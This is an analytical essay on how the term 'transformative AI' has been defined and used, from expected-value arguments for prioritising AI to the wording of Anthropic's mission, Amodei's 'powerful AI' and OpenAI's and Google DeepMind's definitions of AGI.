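The argument for making AI a priority rests on multiplying the chance of a change by its size. Dafoe made this argument at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017, using war as an example. Most wars are small, but a few very large ones cause most of the deaths, so anyone who wants to reduce deaths from war should study the large ones even if they are unlikely. For the same reason, he said, "you can't just round a small number down to zero". He then cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 10–20% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 10 or 20 years. He thought that chance was more than enough to justify devoting a lot of resources to preparing for such machines.

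Dafoe spoke of "transformative AI" in the talk but, as in his agenda a year later, took his probability from forecasts of something much harder to achieve, so the figure was cautious. He treated the danger separately from the probability that such AI would be built. The median researcher in the survey gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, possibly with human extinction. Multiplying that by Dafoe's probability suggests a roughly 0.5–1% chance of such an outcome from AI built in those decades. He would still have considered that a strong reason to act, because so many future lives were at stake.

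The argument fails if its probability comes from a weak definition and its stakes from a strong one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a change on the scale of the industrial revolution has a 5% chance of happening and stakes of 1,000 units, while a change only on the scale of electricity has a 55% chance and stakes of 20 units. The chance of at least an electricity-sized change is then 60%. A rival cause scores 100 on the same scale.

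| Calculation (illustrative numbers) | Expected stakes |
|---|---|
| Larger change only: 5% × 1,000 | 50 |
| Both changes, each with its own probability: (5% × 1,000) + (55% × 20) | 61 |
| Mixed definitions: 60% × 1,000 | 600 |

Mixing definitions wrongly moves AI from below the rival cause to far above it. The error is easy to miss because the phrase "the expected importance of transformative AI" could describe all three lines.

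Readers can easily take a published probability for one kind of AI and attach it to the consequences of another. Someone could take the researchers' even odds of AI that can do half of all tasks by 2028 and attach them to a new industrial revolution. Or they could take the 80% that Davidson reports for human-level AI and attach it to explosive growth, to which he gave at least 10%. Even Karnofsky's 10% estimate was for AI that met his detailed definition, while the case for priority rested on the transition described in his rough definition. If AI that met the detailed definition had an 80% chance of bringing about that transition, his 10% would become 8%, which would hardly have changed his decision. The chance that AI able to do half of all tasks would bring about an industrial revolution could be much lower than 80%.

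One could reply that a weaker transformation may still justify priority. In the example, if the stakes of the electricity-sized change are 100 units instead of 20, the proper total rises to 105, just above the rival's. The argument is legitimate, but it needs separate evidence about how much the smaller change matters and whether money can improve it.

*The first type of transformative AI?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a reason to think that lesser transformations matter. It considers the objection that people should concentrate on AGI because it is ultimately the most important development. It argues that this is an implicit bet that AI will change little before extremely advanced agents arrive, because progress will be too fast for other powerful technologies to develop and spread first. If that bet is wrong, people will face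 AGI in a world that earlier AI has already altered, and work on those earlier changes could affect how well they handle AGI.

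## How AI companies use the term

Forecasters had to decide what would count as transformative AI before they could estimate when it would arrive, but an AI company can use the term without defining it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term in its mission statement and has mostly left it undefined. Its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind write about AGI instead, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tends to write "powerful AI".

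### Preparing for something undefined

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) begins with the founders' belief that AI's impact "might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions", and that an impact of this size could start to arrive within about a decade. The word "transformative" appears twice. Anthropic first writes that there is enough evidence to prepare seriously for a world in which rapid progress leads to "transformative AI systems", and later urges companies, policymakers and civil society to plan how to handle transformative AI. *Core views* neither defines the term nor mentions Open Philanthropy.

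Readers can infer a meaning from the opening comparison to the scientific and industrial revolutions, since the term first appears in the next paragraph. That meaning would be close to Karnofsky's, but Anthropic leaves out the agricultural revolution and adds the scientific one, which is barely visible on Muehlhauser's chart of human well-being. The comparison more naturally refers to the rise of modern science and industry together, which would put the threshold at least as high as Open Philanthropy's. If an impact like that of the Scientific Revolution alone were enough, the threshold would be far lower. Karnofsky had also used the Scientific Revolution as an illustration, so Anthropic's mention of it is weak evidence that the company meant something different.

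Anthropic's forecast was for "broadly human-level AI systems" rather than transformative AI. It put the chance of developing them within a decade at more than 10%, based on trends such as the growth in computation used to train the largest models. In a footnote, it expected this computation to grow about 1,000-fold in five years, compared with the roughly 250-fold increase between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had brought a large jump in ability. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could calculate how much ability the extra computation would bring, and that most of the disagreement among its staff was about this.

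Anthropic's forecast to 2033 resembles Karnofsky's from 2016, which gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036. But Anthropic's was for AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and Karnofsky's also included narrow systems with enormous effects. Anthropic gave no probability for an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution.

It did argue that human-level AI could lead to transformative AI. Human-level systems might automate most or all knowledge work, help to improve AI itself and speed up other technologies, as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was already doing in biology. These are plausible routes to a very large change, but they don't show how likely that change would be once human-level AI existed, so the 10% estimate for human-level AI can't simply be used for transformative AI.

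### A definition for planning

Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, defines the term in *The Checklist* (2024), an essay on what the company would need to do for advanced AI to go well. He uses "transformative AI" to mean broadly human-level AI, or roughly AI that could be a "drop-in replacement for humans in all remote-work-friendly jobs", including AI research and development. He says some people call this AGI, but he avoids that term because others reserve it for systems far beyond human ability.

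Bowman defined "transformative AI" by what the AI could do. He expected such AI to have an "immense, unprecedented impact on the world" as a result of its abilities, but he did not make that impact part of the definition.

A model could meet Bowman's definition without meeting Karnofsky's jobs condition. It might be unable to do most of the world's jobs, because much of the world's work consists of farming, building, cooking and caring for people, which nobody can do remotely. Or it might cost much more than human workers, which Karnofsky's condition rules out. A system that could only do biology, but did it well enough to bring about a new industrial revolution, would be transformative under Karnofsky's definition but not Bowman's.

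The definition is closer to the "virtual professional" that Ajeya Cotra had used as an example at Open Philanthropy, though it doesn't involve economic growth. Bowman doesn't cite Cotra for it, but he writes that most of the essay's ideas came from outside Anthropic and that he could not credit everyone, so he may or may not have drawn on her work.

A definition based on ability suits his purpose, which is to decide what work Anthropic has to finish by when. With a definition based on effects, the company might not know that a deadline had passed until the economic statistics came in. He divides the future into three chapters. In the first, Anthropic's best models "aren't yet TAI", and the company prepares. For example, before early transformative AI arrives, it should be able to protect its models from theft by all but the most sophisticated state attackers. In the second, the models begin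 to qualify as transformative and can do much of the safety research themselves. The third, "Life after TAI", begins when models are broadly superhuman, possibly only months or a few years later.

Even so, Anthropic's formal safety rules at the time didn't depend on the term. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to the protection they needed. Bowman guessed that the first transformative models would need level 4 and the first substantially superhuman ones level 5, but he warned that risk might not rise so neatly with ability. He also said that the essay made no firm commitments for Anthropic and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. His definition is good evidence of how a senior researcher there used the term, but it doesn't establish what the company means by it.

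He avoided "AGI" because people used it in too many ways, but by 2024 "transformative AI" had much the same problem. He later used "AGI" himself, writing about "AGI safety" in a 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog.

### From a subject for planning to a mission

By January 2026, the term was in Anthropic's mission statement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its models to have, and the company uses the text in training them. It says Anthropic's mission is to "ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". It doesn't define the term in that passage, and in the next paragraph it switches to "powerful AI", which it says may be coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.

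Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI that precipitates a transition, whereas the mission statement describes the world passing through transformative AI itself. That wording makes sense if the phrase is short for the whole upheaval that AI causes, or if it refers to a stage like human-level AI in Bowman's scheme, which comes before superhuman AI. The mission would last for very different lengths of time under these two readings. Bowman's stage might last a few years, but the industrial revolution's effects took two centuries to add up to the change on Muehlhauser's chart.

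The constitution says that many copies of Claude, working autonomously, might compress decades of scientific progress into a few years, and that economic growth driven by AI could lift billions of people out of poverty. AI that caused changes this large would probably meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. But the constitution describes these changes as things that models like Claude could soon help bring about, and doesn't make them a condition for calling AI transformative.

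When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave the legal purpose in its certificate of incorporation as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". That purpose does not include the word "transformative", but a more personal passage in the company's regulatory filings does. The Associated Press quoted the passage in a story that ABC News carried as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). In the passage, the company says it hopes to help people pass safely into an era in which transformative AI has "tremendous and potentially decisive influence" on much of what they do.

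The preposition has changed, and this affects the meaning, because a world that goes "through" transformative AI comes out the other side but may stay in an era of it that it goes "into". The passage also describes the influence as something that transformative AI goes on to exert. Much of the sentence would be redundant if the term already meant AI that changes the world, so here it reads more like the name of a kind of system.

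Anthropic also describes its mission without the term. On the web page where Anthropic (2026) announced the filing, the text under "Our mission" refers only to the "vast impact" that AI will have, and to securing its benefits and mitigating its risks. In 2026, Anthropic therefore used "transformative AI", "advanced AI" and "AI" in different places for what it had promised to prepare for.

### Amodei's "powerful AI"

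Amodei defined his own term, "powerful AI", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He used it for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He summarized this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition requires much more capability than Bowman's remote worker, but it also describes what a system can do.

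Amodei kept the term "powerful AI" in 2026. It appears in the subtitle of *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on AI's risks that compares the arrival of such systems to a rite of passage for the human species. The mission statement, published the same month, contains nearly the same idea under a different name. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) uses "powerful AI" again, in discussing the many actors who can build it. His call for a slowdown two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), opens with neither term and refers instead to the capabilities of AI models.

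Amodei's usage is clearest in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He forecasts that powerful AI is likely if current trends continue for another year or two. He separately compares AI's effect on policy to the effect of nuclear weapons on geopolitics and of the industrial revolution on economic and social life. Because "powerful AI" refers only to ability, readers can accept his forecast and reject his comparison, or the reverse. This is harder with "transformative AI", because anyone who agrees that it is coming seems to have agreed about its consequences too.

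### AGI at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) focuses on systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Both criteria concern ability, though OpenAI's comes close to Karnofsky's jobs condition, and the systems described differ less than the labels used for them.

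A company whose mission centres on AGI will eventually face the question of whether it has built it. OpenAI's charter promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. People could disagree about what "close" meant, or whether to count "most" work in OpenAI's definition of AGI by hours or by wages, but they would still be disagreeing about what a machine could do. Google DeepMind's percentile is more precise. A laboratory could in principle test for it before releasing a model, although choosing the tasks would take judgement.

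These definitions don't measure how much a system changes the world. A system could pass either test and stay inside the company, and a narrow system that made devastating cyberattacks easy could fail both. Anthropic's mission covers that narrow system if its effects are large enough, which is the advantage Karnofsky originally saw in the term. But the company never has to announce that transformative AI has arrived, and its mission statement contains no promise that takes effect if it does.

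### Whether a mission should be this loose

There is a good case for leaving the term open. In 2023 Anthropic did not know what form future systems would take, or whether they would act independently or only produce information for people. It worried both that AI might pursue the wrong goals and that it might disrupt jobs, economies and the balance of power, and such disruption doesn't require human-level machines. If Anthropic had tied its mission to one kind of system, the mission might have become obsolete, or the company could have ignored serious harm from a system that fell outside the definition. It can set thresholds in more specific documents, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy, and revise them as knowledge improves.

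Anthropic's mission of helping the world through the transition is compatible with almost any conduct, including racing, slowing down, and slowing down only if everyone else does. Askell and colleagues call building a potentially dangerous technology a "calculated bet", arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. In September 2026 Amodei argued that developers must slow down. A month later, after a close reading of the company's share filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone and that its core business plan was to use AI to speed up the development of better AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he wrote that the company wants to "claim Big Mission" while sounding as normal as possible.

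The law isn't much of a check either. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board, though Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Experts told the Associated Press that these arrangements leave the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expected the real test to come when that benefit conflicts with profit.

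Defining "transformative AI" would not remove this leeway, because "safely" is just as vague. The constitution narrows the meaning of "safely" a little by adding that humanity can get some things wrong but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". A definition would still let outsiders tell whether the transition had begun, and so whether a promise about it was due. A loose mission is reasonable if a company's specific commitments are firm and checkable, but it is much less reassuring if the company can rewrite those commitments whenever they become expensive.

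### Personal links

The people who coined the term and Anthropic's founders knew each other well. Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded the company, advised on Karnofsky's 2016 forecast. They had probably come across his concept by then, if not his exact wording. Dafoe's 2018 agenda for AI governance research thanks Amodei, Olah and Karnofsky. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, and he and Olah are among the constitution's named authors. Joe Carlsmith, one of its two lead authors, had also worked at Open Philanthropy.

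Given so much contact, Anthropic's founders probably didn't come up with the term independently. But contact doesn't show where the wording of any particular text came from. By 2023 the term was common in governance research, in forecasting and on the Effective Altruism Forum, and anyone drafting *Core views* could have picked it up there. Karnofsky joined Anthropic two years after it published *Core views*, so his job there can't explain the wording. Comparisons with the industrial revolution are also too common to identify a source. A citation, an early draft or an author's recollection would be much better evidence.

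The links are even weaker evidence that Anthropic adopted the 2016 meaning. Bowman worked with people who had known the term since its first year and discussed strategy with colleagues across the company, but still defined transformative AI by the jobs it could do.
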